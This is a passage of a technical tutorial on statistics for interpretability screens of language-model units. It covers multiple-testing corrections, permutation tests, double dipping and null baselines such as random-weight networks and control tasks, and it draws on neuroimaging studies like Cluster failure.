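The problem is larger in a language model. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 residual-stream coordinates per layer has 131,072 units to test. If none of them is related to refusal, a screen at p < 0.05 will still flag about 6,554 as significant.

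### Limiting the chance of any false positive

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps it below a chosen level $\alpha$ by dividing that level by the number of tests $m$. A unit is significant only if

$$p_j \le \frac{\alpha}{m}$$

With 131,072 units and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is $3.8\times10^{-7}$. In a large sample, meeting it requires a t-statistic of about 5.1 in absolute value, compared with 1.96 for a single test.

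The proof takes one line. If $m_0$ of the units have no real effect, each has a probability of at most $\alpha/m$ of passing, and the probability that at least one passes cannot exceed the sum of these probabilities:

$$P(\text{at least one false positive}) \le m_0\,\frac{\alpha}{m} \le \alpha$$

The sum is an upper limit however the tests are related, so the correction needs no assumption about dependence, but it misses weaker effects. With 5,000 refused and 5,000 answered prompts, a unit needs a Cohen's $d$ of about 0.10 to pass. With 100 of each, it needs about 0.74, because small samples estimate the difference in means less precisely and the t-distribution has thicker tails.

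The number $m$ has to include every test the researcher ran. Someone who screens for ten behaviours, or who tries the last token, the average and the maximum and reports whichever works best, has run 131,072 tests several times over. The threshold rises slowly as $m$ grows. Screening the 1.8 million residual-stream SAE features that He and colleagues trained for one Qwen3 model would require a t-statistic of about 5.6 instead of 5.1.

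Holm's procedure is a slightly more lenient version of Bonferroni. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and only the units before it are significant.

Holm's procedure limits the family-wise error rate to the same level as Bonferroni, again under any dependence. When it reaches the first unit with no real effect, all $m_0$ such units are still on the list, so the threshold is at most $\alpha/m_0$. The probability that any of them has a p-value that small is at most $\alpha$. Holm's thresholds are never stricter than Bonferroni's, so it always finds at least as many units, and a researcher has no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni. In a large screen the two are practically the same, because after 100 significant units Holm's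 divisor has only fallen from 131,072 to 130,972.

### Limiting the share of false positives

A researcher who plans to follow up a few hundred units can usually tolerate some false ones. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the units declared significant, counted as zero when there are none. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which has three steps:

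1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$.
2. Find the largest rank $k$ for which $p_{(k)} \le \alpha k/m$.
3. Declare the $k$ units with the smallest p-values significant.

The threshold depends on how many units pass it. If $k$ units pass a threshold of $\alpha k/m$, chance alone should account for at most about $m \times \alpha k/m = \alpha k$ of them, or a fraction $\alpha$.

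Ten p-values are enough to compare the procedures at the 0.05 level. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.005 throughout.

| Rank $k$ | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
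| 8 | 0.3 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Without correction, six p-values are below 0.05. Two of them pass Bonferroni. Two also pass Holm, which stops at the third-smallest p-value because 0.009 is above its threshold of 0.0063. Five pass Benjamini–Hochberg, because the fifth-smallest p-value, 0.021, is below its threshold of 0.025 and no larger p-value is below its own threshold.

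Holm stops at the first p-value that fails its threshold, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg treats every p-value up to the last one that passes as significant. If the fourth p-value were 0.0205, it would miss its threshold of 0.020 but still be significant under Benjamini–Hochberg because the fifth one passes.

The two kinds of correction give very different thresholds in a large screen. If 1,000 of the 131,072 units are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.05, the p-value threshold was about 0.00038, which corresponds to a t-statistic of about 3.6 and is a thousand times the Bonferroni threshold. The researcher should expect up to about 50 false positives among the 1,000 but can't tell from the correction which units they are.

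The 5% also applies only to the complete list. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 units simply respond to the word "sorry", and the researcher sets them aside as uninteresting. All 50 or so false positives may be among the remaining 100, so about half of the units the researcher discusses could be false positives. Anyone making a claim about one named unit should therefore use a family-wise correction.

### Tests that depend on each other

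Unlike Bonferroni and Holm, Benjamini–Hochberg needs an assumption about how the tests depend on each other. When the tests are independent, its false discovery rate equals $\alpha$ times the share of units without a real effect, so it never exceeds $\alpha$. The same limit holds under positive regression dependence. One-sided tests on jointly normal statistics meet this condition if no two statistics are negatively correlated.

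A screen of network units does not meet this condition, because units correlate in both directions and the tests are usually two-sided. For about twenty years, statisticians widely believed that Benjamini–Hochberg kept the false discovery rate within its chosen level for two-sided tests on normally distributed statistics with any pattern of correlation, because simulations kept supporting this. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, disproved it with a counterexample that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro found in about 90 minutes. In the counterexample, 96% of the tests have no real effect, and one shared random factor pushes their statistics in one direction and those of the real effects in the other. For some values of the factor, more real effects pass, which loosens the threshold just when more null statistics land in the tails. At a chosen level of 0.01,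 the false discovery rate is above 0.0104.

That excess is tiny, but Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, constructed worse cases. At a chosen level of 0.05, the true false discovery rate can reach at least 0.063 for two-sided tests and 0.081 for one-sided tests. The ratio of the true rate to the chosen level has no upper limit as the level approaches zero.

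Shang and Guo (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*, proved that the inflation stays bounded for any number of tests if the correlation between two tests fades as they get farther apart in the list. This condition is natural for genes along a chromosome or measurements over time, but the result offers little reassurance about neurons because their order within a layer is arbitrary.

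The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure controls the false discovery rate under any dependence at all. It runs Benjamini–Hochberg at the stricter level

$$\frac{\alpha}{1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1m}$$

For 131,072 tests the denominator is about 12.4, so a level of 0.05 becomes 0.004. Only the smallest of the ten p-values above passes, one fewer than with Bonferroni. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (Kinger, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) used this procedure to test 6,320 possible connections between the neurons of a small worm. The p-values came from overlapping stretches of the same recordings and from one shared model, so the researchers did not know how the tests depended on each other. They partly offset the procedure's strictness by setting the level at 0.10.

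Most screens of language models probably do not need the full correction. Shang and Guo note that the distributions that make it necessary are far from bell curves. A false discovery rate of 6% instead of 5% would also seldom change what a researcher does next.

Correlation between units does more harm by making the number of false positives in a single screen unpredictable. Every unit is tested on the same prompts, so if the refused prompts happen to be slightly more formal than the answered ones, thousands of units that respond to formality will shift together. One screen may have almost no false positives and the next may have thousands. The false discovery rate is an average over such screens, so it may not describe the one the researcher runs.

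### Shuffling the labels

Bonferroni is valid for correlated units but stricter than it needs to be. If 131,072 units consisted of 1,000 groups of identical copies, there would really be only 1,000 tests, and a t-statistic of about 4.05 would be enough instead of 5.1. A permutation test finds the right threshold without any model of the correlations:

1. Compute the t-statistic of every unit with the real behaviour labels.
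2. Shuffle the labels across the prompts, using the same shuffle for every unit, and compute all the t-statistics again.
3. Record the largest absolute t-statistic among all the units.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times, and use the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed as the threshold.

Shuffling breaks any link between the labels and the activations, so the largest t-statistics from the shuffles show how large the maximum gets by chance. A screen contains a false positive exactly when the largest t-statistic among the units without an effect is above the threshold. Limiting how often the maximum exceeds the threshold therefore limits the family-wise error rate.

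The test adapts to correlation because each prompt keeps its complete set of activations and only its label changes. Units that move together in the real data also move together in every shuffle. Identical copies contribute one chance of a large maximum between them, and unrelated units contribute one each. This is why the permutation test in Fritsch's tutorial found 11 significant voxels where Bonferroni found 3. (The tutorial uses a lenient 10% level and only 200 shuffles to save time, and recommends 10,000 for real work.)

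With $B$ shuffles and maxima $M_1, \dots, M_B$, the corrected p-value of unit $j$ is

$$\tilde p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{b : M_b \ge |t_j|\}}{B + 1}$$

A thousand shuffles are enough for this, even with a million units, because the researcher only needs to find the cutoff for the top 5% of the maxima. Computing a separate p-value for each unit and then applying Bonferroni would take at least 2.6 million shuffles to reach a p-value of $3.8\times10^{-7}$.

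Permutation also avoids relying on the t-distribution's formula for the p-value, which can be badly wrong for SAE features far out in the tail, where a Bonferroni threshold lies. Suppose a model refuses 50 prompts out of 1,000, and an SAE feature unrelated to refusal is active on just two prompts, with equal strength. The model will have refused both about one time in 400. When that happens, the ordinary t-statistic is 6.3 and its p-value is below one in a billion, so the feature easily passes Bonferroni. A screen with 1,000 such features would contain two or three false positives on average.

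A rarely active feature can match the behaviour by chance and produce an extreme test statistic. In a permutation test, the shuffles produce such matches as often as they would occur with no real effect, which raises the significance threshold. This higher threshold applies to every unit, so a group of very rare features can hide real effects elsewhere. Dropping rare features beforehand, or using a statistic less affected by rarity, avoids this.

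The shuffles have to preserve the structure of the data, so all tokens from one prompt must share a label and a group of paraphrases must move as a block. A plain shuffle breaks the link between refusal and the unit, but it also breaks the link between refusal and covariates such as prompt length. To avoid this, Winkler and colleagues recommend removing the covariates' contribution from the activations, shuffling what is left and adding the contribution back. Shuffling tests only whether an association exists. Testing whether training produced it would take a comparison such as a network with random weights.

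### Corrections that use the layout of the brain

To avoid Bonferroni's strictness, SPM uses random-field theory, which treats the map of test statistics as a smooth surface. The software estimates how smooth the map is and measures its size in resels (resolution elements), blocks about as wide as the blur. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* roughly compares the result to a Bonferroni correction, but the threshold depends on the number of resels and not only on the number of voxels. A smoother map has fewer resels and so a lower threshold.

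Cluster-size inference tests groups of voxels. The analyst picks a cluster-forming threshold, such as p < 0.01, and finds every group of touching voxels that all pass it. A cluster is significant if it is larger than chance would produce in a map of that smoothness. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* explains that size matters because two neighbouring voxels are less likely to both pass a threshold by chance than one is. This makes the test sensitive to weak effects that cover a wide area, but a significant cluster does not show that any particular voxel in it responds to the task.

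The gain in sensitivity can be large. In Fritsch's tutorial, the permutation test on single voxels found 11 significant voxels, while a related method that also counts support from each voxel's neighbours found 1,448.

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested whether these methods achieve their stated error rates. They used scans of healthy volunteers resting without a task. They made up task timings, put the volunteers into random groups, and ran about three million group analyses with the three most common software packages. Since nobody had performed a task, any significant result was a false positive, and a correct method at the 5% level should have produced one in 5% of the analyses.

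The false-positive rate for tests of single voxels stayed at or below 5%. Cluster-size tests with a cluster-forming threshold of p = 0.01 produced false positives in 50% or more of the analyses, according to Nichols's summary in the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016). With a threshold of 0.001, the rate was much lower but still almost always above 5%. An informal rule used by many researchers, which required p < 0.001 and at least ten touching voxels without formal correction, did worse still. *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2015), an earlier version of the study, reported that this rule gave false positives in 50% to 90% of the analyses with nearly all the software.

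Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, explain that this happened because the theory wrongly assumes that the correlation between voxels falls off with distance like a bell curve and that smoothness is the same all over the brain. In real scans, smoothness varies from place to place, and distant voxels are more alike than the theory assumes, so large clusters form by chance more often than it predicts.

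Lowering the significance level from 5% to 1% in the 2018 study did not solve the problem. False positives should have fallen to a fifth of their earlier number, but fell only to 69%. The permutation test requires neither assumption, and its false-positive rate was the correct 5% in every comparison of two groups. It failed in some tests of a single group, where the analyst flips signs because shuffling labels is impossible. These failures were partly due to noise from breathing and heartbeat.

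It is less clear how much this affected published findings. Flandin and Friston, who work on SPM, replied in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* that cluster inference fails only with a low cluster-forming threshold, and that this was a known limit of the approximations. The original article had also seemed to cast doubt on 40,000 studies. Nichols roughly estimated that about 3,500 had used the worst setting and 13,000 had used no correction at all. He did not think all of these were wrong, since a strong effect would survive a better test.

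Random-field theory and cluster-size inference do not transfer to the units of a language model because the units have no spatial layout. Renumbering a layer's neurons would change both the clusters and the threshold. A researcher could instead define neighbours as, for example, units whose activations correlate, but the theory behind the thresholds would not apply, so the thresholds would have to come from a permutation test. Token positions have a natural order, so cluster methods could make sense for finding where in a prompt a single unit responds.

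The study's design transfers to neural networks better than the methods it examined. A researcher can repeatedly split prompts of the same kind into two arbitrary groups, run the complete screen each time and count how often it finds anything. Eklund and colleagues needed public archives of data from hundreds of volunteers to do this, whereas a language model can supply as many prompts as the check requires.

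### Significant but too small to matter

A correction guards against differences that arise by chance, but not against real differences too small to be of interest. With enough prompts, even these small differences pass the Bonferroni threshold. With 100,000 prompts in each group, a $d$ of 0.023 passes, although at that size a refused prompt has a higher activation than a prompt from the other group only 50.6% of the time.

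Because a language model's layers keep mixing their inputs, almost any difference between two sets of prompts will slightly change almost every unit's activation. The null hypothesis of exactly zero difference is then false for nearly all units, and a correct test with enough data will reject it.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Atomic Literary Styling*, compared the MLP neurons of GPT-2 Medium on Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and on imitations written by GPT-4. Of 32,768 neurons in the last eight layers, 27,122 (83%) were significant at p < 0.05, where chance would give 5%. The count is not reliable evidence about any one neuron, because the threshold is uncorrected, the passages overlap, and the paper gives the largest effect as 1.4 in one place and 3.12 in another. Still, we should expect a high count from two texts that differ in vocabulary, punctuation and sentence length,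 and a list of 83% of the neurons does little to narrow down where the model represents literary style.

A screen therefore also needs a minimum effect size. The simplest rule is to keep units that are significant after correction and have an estimated $|d|$ above a limit $\delta$. This is a little too generous, since a unit whose true effect is just below the limit will be above it in about half of all samples. A stricter rule replaces the null hypothesis of no effect with the hypothesis that the effect is no larger than $\delta$, and requires

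$$|\hat d_j| - c \cdot \text{SE}(\hat d_j) > \delta$$

where SE is the standard error and $c$ is the corrected threshold for the t-statistic. With 5,000 prompts per group the standard error of $\hat d$ is about 0.02. For $\delta = 0.5$ and $c = 5.1$, a unit needs an estimate of at least 0.6. Under this rule more prompts make the screen more accurate, and they no longer make the list of trivial units longer.

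The researcher has to choose $\delta$ based on what the unit is for, since there is no statistical rule for it. Converting $d$ into how often a refused prompt has a higher activation than a prompt from the other group makes this easier. If both groups follow bell curves, that is 64% of the time for a $d$ of 0.5, 76% for 1 and 92% for 2. Detecting refusals with a single unit would take a $d$ of well over 2, while 0.5 may be enough for a first list of candidates. The researcher should choose $\delta$ before running the screen, because otherwise they can set it to keep a favourite unit.

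### Choosing units and measuring them on the same prompts

A unit can pass a threshold because its effect is large, or because its effect is moderate and the sample happened to exaggerate it. Effect estimates for the selected units are therefore too high on average when they come from the same prompts used to select them.

In a screen with 100 prompts in each group, only estimates of $d$ above 0.74 pass Bonferroni, so about one in 800 units with a true $d$ of 0.3 gets through. Each unit that does has an estimated effect at least two and a half times its true one. The correction has worked as intended, since these units do have an effect, but the reported size is far too large. A stricter threshold makes the exaggeration worse.

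Bennett and colleagues distinguish this error from the problem of multiple tests and credit two 2009 articles with drawing attention to it. Vul and colleagues examined the very high correlations that imaging studies had reported between brain activity and emotion, personality and social behaviour. Kriegeskorte and colleagues described the general problem in neuroscience as circular analysis, or double dipping. Typically, a researcher picks the voxels that correlate most strongly with a personality score and then reports the strength of those same correlations. Noise that raised a voxel's correlation also made the researcher more likely to pick it.

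The error is largest when a researcher skips the threshold and keeps the top $k$ units. This rule always returns $k$ units, even if none are linked to the behaviour. Suppose all 131,072 units contain only independent noise, again with 100 prompts per group. The best unit will typically have a $|d|$ of about 0.66, and all of the top 100 will be above roughly 0.48, which many researchers would call a medium effect.

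Combining these units makes the chance result look even stronger. If the researcher flips the sign of the units that are lower on refused prompts and averages all 100, their noise partly cancels while the chance differences add up. The average has a $d$ of about 5, so a refused prompt will score higher than an answered one more than 99.9% of the time on the original prompts, but only half the time on new ones.

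A top-$k$ rule thus controls neither the family-wise error rate nor the false discovery rate, and neither does a fixed percentage, such as the top 1% that some language-model studies keep. If no unit has a real effect, every unit on the list is a false positive, and if 10,000 units have one, a list of 100 leaves out at least 9,900. The rule is still a reasonable way to pick candidates when a researcher has time to examine only 100 units by other means, but it provides no evidence that any of them is linked to the behaviour.

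Measuring the chosen units on prompts that weren't used to choose them removes the bias. The simplest design screens units on one half of the prompts and tests the selected ones on the other half. Bennett and colleagues point out that the initial screen can then use a lenient threshold, because the independent half determines which units are significant. If 200 units pass the screen, the Bonferroni correction on the other half divides the significance threshold by only 200, and a t-statistic of about 3.7 is enough. The disadvantage is that each half has fewer prompts, which matters when the behaviour is rare. Kinger and colleagues reduced this problem by splitting their recordings into five parts. They fitted their model on four parts, computed the test statistics on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing.

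*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) shows how much a selection can change on new text. The researchers selected 71 SAE features of the language model Pythia-410M on 18 contexts and evaluated them on 18 others. On the new contexts, 14 of the 71 were never active. Some loss is normal for features that are active on few tokens, but the researchers could not have seen it from the original 18 contexts alone.

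New prompts also have to come from different templates than the old ones. If a researcher writes 1,000 prompts from ten templates and splits them at random, both halves contain all ten templates, and a unit that responds to one template's wording will pass in both. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this problem in a study of how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. Its 32,000 prompts come from ten sentence templates, 40 subject words and 20 distractor words. Calibration, feature selection, validation, testing and a final confirmation each use separate templates and words.

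Using this many separate sets is useful because a held-out set is no longer independent once it influences a decision. If a disappointing result on the test prompts leads the researcher to change the pooling rule and rerun the screen, the choice of units now depends on those prompts. The researcher then needs new prompts for a fair estimate. Getting them takes little more than another run of the model when the behaviour is common, but a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 prompts may leave too few examples for even one split.

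## What counts as no effect

In the screens described so far, a small corrected p-value is evidence only against the hypothesis that a unit's activation is unrelated to the behaviour label. Researchers usually want to know more, such as whether the model learned to represent the behaviour. A network with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on its input, so they can correlate with any label that also depends on the input.

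Suppose a network gives every token a random vector, and a researcher averages one coordinate over the 50 tokens of each film review. If the random values have a standard deviation of 1, the averages have a standard deviation of about 0.14. Suppose the word "awful" happens to have the value 2 on this coordinate, so a review that contains it once scores 0.04 higher. If 30% of negative reviews and 5% of positive ones contain the word, the group means differ by 0.01, a Cohen's $d$ of 0.07. With about 10,400 reviews in each group, the coordinate passes a Bonferroni correction for 131,072 tests. The correction worked as intended, because the difference is real and would appear again in new reviews. But the difference comes from the words in the reviews, not from anything the network learned about them.

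*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports the same effect in image networks with random weights, screened unit by unit. At p < 0.001, an average of about 250 of the 43,264 units in the fifth layer responded more strongly to faces than to other images, compared with about 22 expected by chance. In the first two layers, the share of such units was no higher than chance.

A computational null is a comparison system known to lack the mechanism the researcher is looking for, such as the same network with random weights. If a screen finds as much in the random network as in the trained one, its results are not evidence that training produced anything.

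### Sentiment in a random BERT

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue for computational nulls in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), using an experiment modelled on the salmon scan. They gave the language model BERT random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens, and looked for signs of positive or negative sentiment.

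They first tested, one at a time, the principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. Several correlated significantly with sentiment. They then trained a linear probe, a linear model that predicts a label from many units jointly, and its accuracy on held-out sentences was above chance.

The team deliberately left the correlations uncorrected. They say that correcting for the number of tests removes this artefact but not the harder cases. For instance, the correction would do little about a probe that predicts accurately on sentences it was not fitted to, because a random network preserves some information about which words a sentence contains. The team also lists earlier studies that found plausible results in random networks, including maps of which parts of an input matter most and small subnetworks, called circuits, that appear to carry out a task.

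Méloux and colleagues separate four reasons why an explanation of a network can be wrong. Estimation error comes from limited data. Misspecification means none of the explanations under consideration is right, as when a screen tests single units for a behaviour that depends on a combination of them. Non-identifiability means several incompatible explanations fit the data equally well, for example because the network has redundant causal pathways. A mismatch between estimand and claim means the researcher measured one quantity but made a claim about another, such as reporting a mechanism after measuring only a correlation.

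Some researchers consider non-identifiability the root of most of the field's problems. Larger samples and corrections for the number of tests reduce only estimation error. Comparing a model with random networks guards against the common mistake of treating information already present in the input as something the model learned.

### A formal test against random networks

The test in the paper's appendix starts with a measure of how well an explanation works, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher computes it for the trained network, then repeats the entire analysis on $B$ random networks. The p-value has the same form as for shuffled labels: one plus the number of random networks that score at least as high, divided by $B+1$. If the trained network were just another random one, it would be equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ networks, so it would come first with probability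 $1/(B+1)$. This is also the smallest p-value the test can give, about 0.048 for 20 random networks and 0.0099 for 100. The test is valid for any number of random networks, but a researcher who tests all twelve layers of BERT with a Bonferroni correction at the 0.05 level needs at least 239 of them for any layer to be significant.

Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three probing tasks. For sentiment, they used 1,000 review sentences to train probes on each layer of the trained BERT and of 100 random copies. Probes on every trained layer did much better than guessing, but none differed significantly from those on the random copies. The trained network's advantage did grow in the later layers.

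The second task was to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. Only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The team warns that the other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is already available from the token embeddings, the vectors the network starts with.

The third task was to predict where places are from activations in Pythia-160M, a small language model. When the model had random weights, the probe explained about 38% of the variance at the last layer. The probe scored about 25 standard deviations higher on the trained model's final layers than on the random ones, so training had clearly added spatial information. If the probes had been compared with guessing, all three tasks would have counted as successes, and the results would have overstated how much the models had learned.

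A unit-by-unit version of this test is impractical, because units do not match across networks and correcting for so many tests would require millions of random networks. Researchers can instead compare whole screens. They run the same prompts through 20 random networks and record the largest absolute $d$ in each, using the trained model's refusal labels because random networks cannot refuse. If a unit in the trained model has an absolute $d$ above all 20 values, its association with refusal is stronger than any found in the random networks.

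Comparing a trained network with a random one requires a statistic that means the same thing in both. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an SAE score that was higher for a random network than for a trained one. The score measures how much an intervention changes a probe's accuracy, relative to the network's starting accuracy, which was much lower in the random network.

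*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with brain recordings, calls random-weight models "a matched reference, not a permutation null". Shuffled labels are a null in the strict sense, because if label and activation are unrelated, the real labels are equivalent to another random shuffle. A trained network is clearly not another random network, so random-weight models are not a null in this sense. Beating them shows that training made a difference, but the difference could be something as simple as the scale of the activations.

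### What each null rules out

Méloux and colleagues point out that different nulls answer different questions, and recommend that researchers report which one they used. The main nulls differ in how much of the original system they preserve.

| Null | What stays the same | What a result that beats it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | All activations | A chance match between unit and label |
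| Control task | All activations, and a fixed label for each word | An effect that any labelling of the words would produce |
| Randomly rotated activations | All the information in the layer | An effect as strong in arbitrary directions as in single units |
| Re-initialised blocks | The trained weights elsewhere | An effect that needs no training in those blocks |
| Random weights | Architecture and input text | An effect that architecture and input produce without training |

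A partly trained checkpoint can also serve as a null, if the researcher wants to know whether an effect arose late in training.

Random rotation, which is especially relevant to screens, multiplies a layer's activation vector by a random orthogonal matrix. This preserves all lengths and angles, so a linear probe can do as well as before, but each new coordinate is a mixture of all the old ones. Suppose the mean activations for refused and answered prompts in a layer of 4,096 coordinates are five standard deviations apart, and the variation within each group is equal and independent in every direction. After a rotation, a typical coordinate has a $d$ of about $5/\sqrt{4096} = 0.08$, and the best of the 4,096 has about 0.3. An original unit with a $d$ of 2 would stand out. If the best original unit also has a $d$ of about 0.3, a linear probe on the whole layer can still separate refused from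 answered prompts, but single units separate them no better than arbitrary directions do.

Researchers can also make a shuffled-label test stricter by restricting the shuffle. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) describes the choice of null as one of the study's most consequential decisions. The study looked for known regulatory links between genes in the internal vectors of biological models. Genes that are active together might have similar vectors for that reason alone, so one null shuffled labels only among gene pairs with similar levels of joint activity and similar numbers of connections. Similarly, a refusal screen could shuffle labels only among prompts with the same topic and a similar length. The study's strictest check required a result to exceed the 95th percentile of every null.

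Two null distributions with similar means can lead to different conclusions if their spreads differ. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) tests directions in activation space, including ones for refusal, against random labels and random directions. These two controls differed more in spread than in mean, so the researchers measured each result relative to a control in units of that control's spread.

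### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed a related problem with probes. A probe with enough parameters and data can learn almost any labelling of words, so high accuracy may come from the probe memorising labels rather than from what the model represents. For a part-of-speech task with 45 tags, they therefore built a control task that gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

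They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its tiny advantage on the real task is poor evidence that the model represents grammar in a form that only a more complex probe can read. The control also changed how two layers compared. ELMo's first layer had the higher accuracy on the real task (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had the wider gap between the two tasks (31.4 points against 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word.

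*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the design because the control task is so unlike language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but has a single tag in the control task. The best possible model for the control task memorises the words it has seen and predicts the most common tag for the rest.

A one-unit regression has too few coefficients to memorise a vocabulary, but a screen can still use a control task to check for effects of vocabulary. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) did something similar in *The Signs Were Always There*. They screened every residual-stream coordinate of four language models for 175 concepts, such as animals, emotions and professions, each represented by 50 words. They scored each coordinate from 0.5 (no separation) to 1 (perfect separation) by how well its sign separated a concept's words from the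 rest of the vocabulary.

For a null comparison, the researchers repeated the search 100 times with 50 random words. Taking the best of thousands of coordinates inflates the score, so even a random set scores above 0.5. In Google's Gemma 3-4B, the 95th percentile of the best scores for random sets was 0.631, while real concepts averaged 0.877. Concepts also passed this null in the other three models. In three further controls with random weights, the search found 0, 0 and 11 of the 175 concepts, and the researchers traced the remaining signal to the input embeddings.

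The concept screen did much better against random weights than the sentiment probes did, probably because of how the words were divided. Film reviews reuse the same words to signal sentiment, so a probe can predict sentiment from a random network that keeps those words distinct. In the concept screen, each word appears once and on its own. Random vectors for "cat" and "horse" have nothing in common, so a coordinate can group the two words only if their vectors already reflect their meaning.

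### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A screen of SAE features depends on the SAE having found something in the model. Researchers often check this with automated interpretability. A language model describes each SAE feature from examples of text where the feature is active, then uses the description to judge where it is active in other text. The feature's score is the accuracy of these judgments. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a high score depends on the transformer having been trained.

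One study trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of the same models. One version replaced all the weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Another kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything else, and a third used the weights from before training began. As a control that should fail, the study also fed the trained model a fresh random vector every time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

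For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. For the smallest models, the trained version did better. The SAEs also reconstructed activations about as well in many of the random networks as in the trained ones.

The SAE features themselves differed between the trained and randomised models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across different tokens. In the trained model, the spread increased in later layers, as we would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models, features tended to be active on one token or a few, and did not become more complex with depth. A description such as "active on the word *because*" is easy to write and verify, so it scores highly in either kind of network.

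The team recommends routinely comparing results with those from randomised models and measuring how abstract SAE features are. They suggest that random layers may preserve sparse structure already present in language, or may create some of it, but they do not determine the mechanism. A readable description of an SAE feature found by a screen therefore does not show that training produced the feature, even if its link with refusal is statistically solid.

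Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the SAE rather than the trained model. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let each decoder direction move only a limited distance from its random start. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On predicting a label from one or a few SAE features, they scored 0.69 against 0.72. This second test is similar to a screen, so finding a good predictor among tens of thousands of SAE features is weak evidence that the SAE learned the right directions.

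However, the limited-movement baseline is less random than it sounds. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a target at right angles to that start. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also reports that fully trained SAEs did markedly better than a control of this kind on a harder test, which involved changing a few SAE features to control how a model identifies who receives an object in a sentence.

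### Shifting recordings in time

Neuroscientists who screen living neurons need a null that preserves the timing of their data. In *INTENSE*, Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026) recorded hippocampal neurons in 16 mice exploring an arena, using a fluorescent protein whose brightness follows a neuron's activity. They tested each neuron against 17 variables, such as position, speed and rearing, using mutual information. This measure is zero only when two variables are independent, so it can detect any kind of dependence.

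The fluorescence takes one to two seconds to fade, and a mouse's position also changes slowly. Two slow signals often drift together by chance. In simulated data where 5% of the pairs were related, only 6% to 13% of the detections were correct when tests treated each moment as independent. Shuffling individual moments doesn't help, because it destroys the slow drift and makes chance matches look rarer than they are.

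A circular shift solves this by sliding the behaviour record along the neural record by a random amount and moving whatever runs off the end back to the beginning. This preserves the pattern of each signal over time but breaks the alignment between them. The team excluded shifts within 10 seconds of the best alignment because they would have preserved some of the real relationship.

They accepted a pair at p < 0.001 without correcting for the number of tests, because a family-wise correction would have made the same neuron pass in a session with few neurons and fail in one with many. They also required at least 0.04 bits of information above chance, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.23 for normally distributed variables. To find out how many false positives these two criteria allowed, they ran the full procedure on deliberately misaligned data, including one mouse's neurons paired with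 another mouse's behaviour.

With the p-value threshold alone, about 5 to 6 in every 1,000 pairs from these misaligned mouse recordings passed, several times the intended rate. The software had searched a four-second window for each pair's best delay between brain and behaviour, but it did not repeat that search for the shifts used to compute the p-value. Adding the information threshold reduced the pass rate to about 0.5 in 1,000. The team estimates that 2% to 3% of the 9,598 accepted pairs are false.

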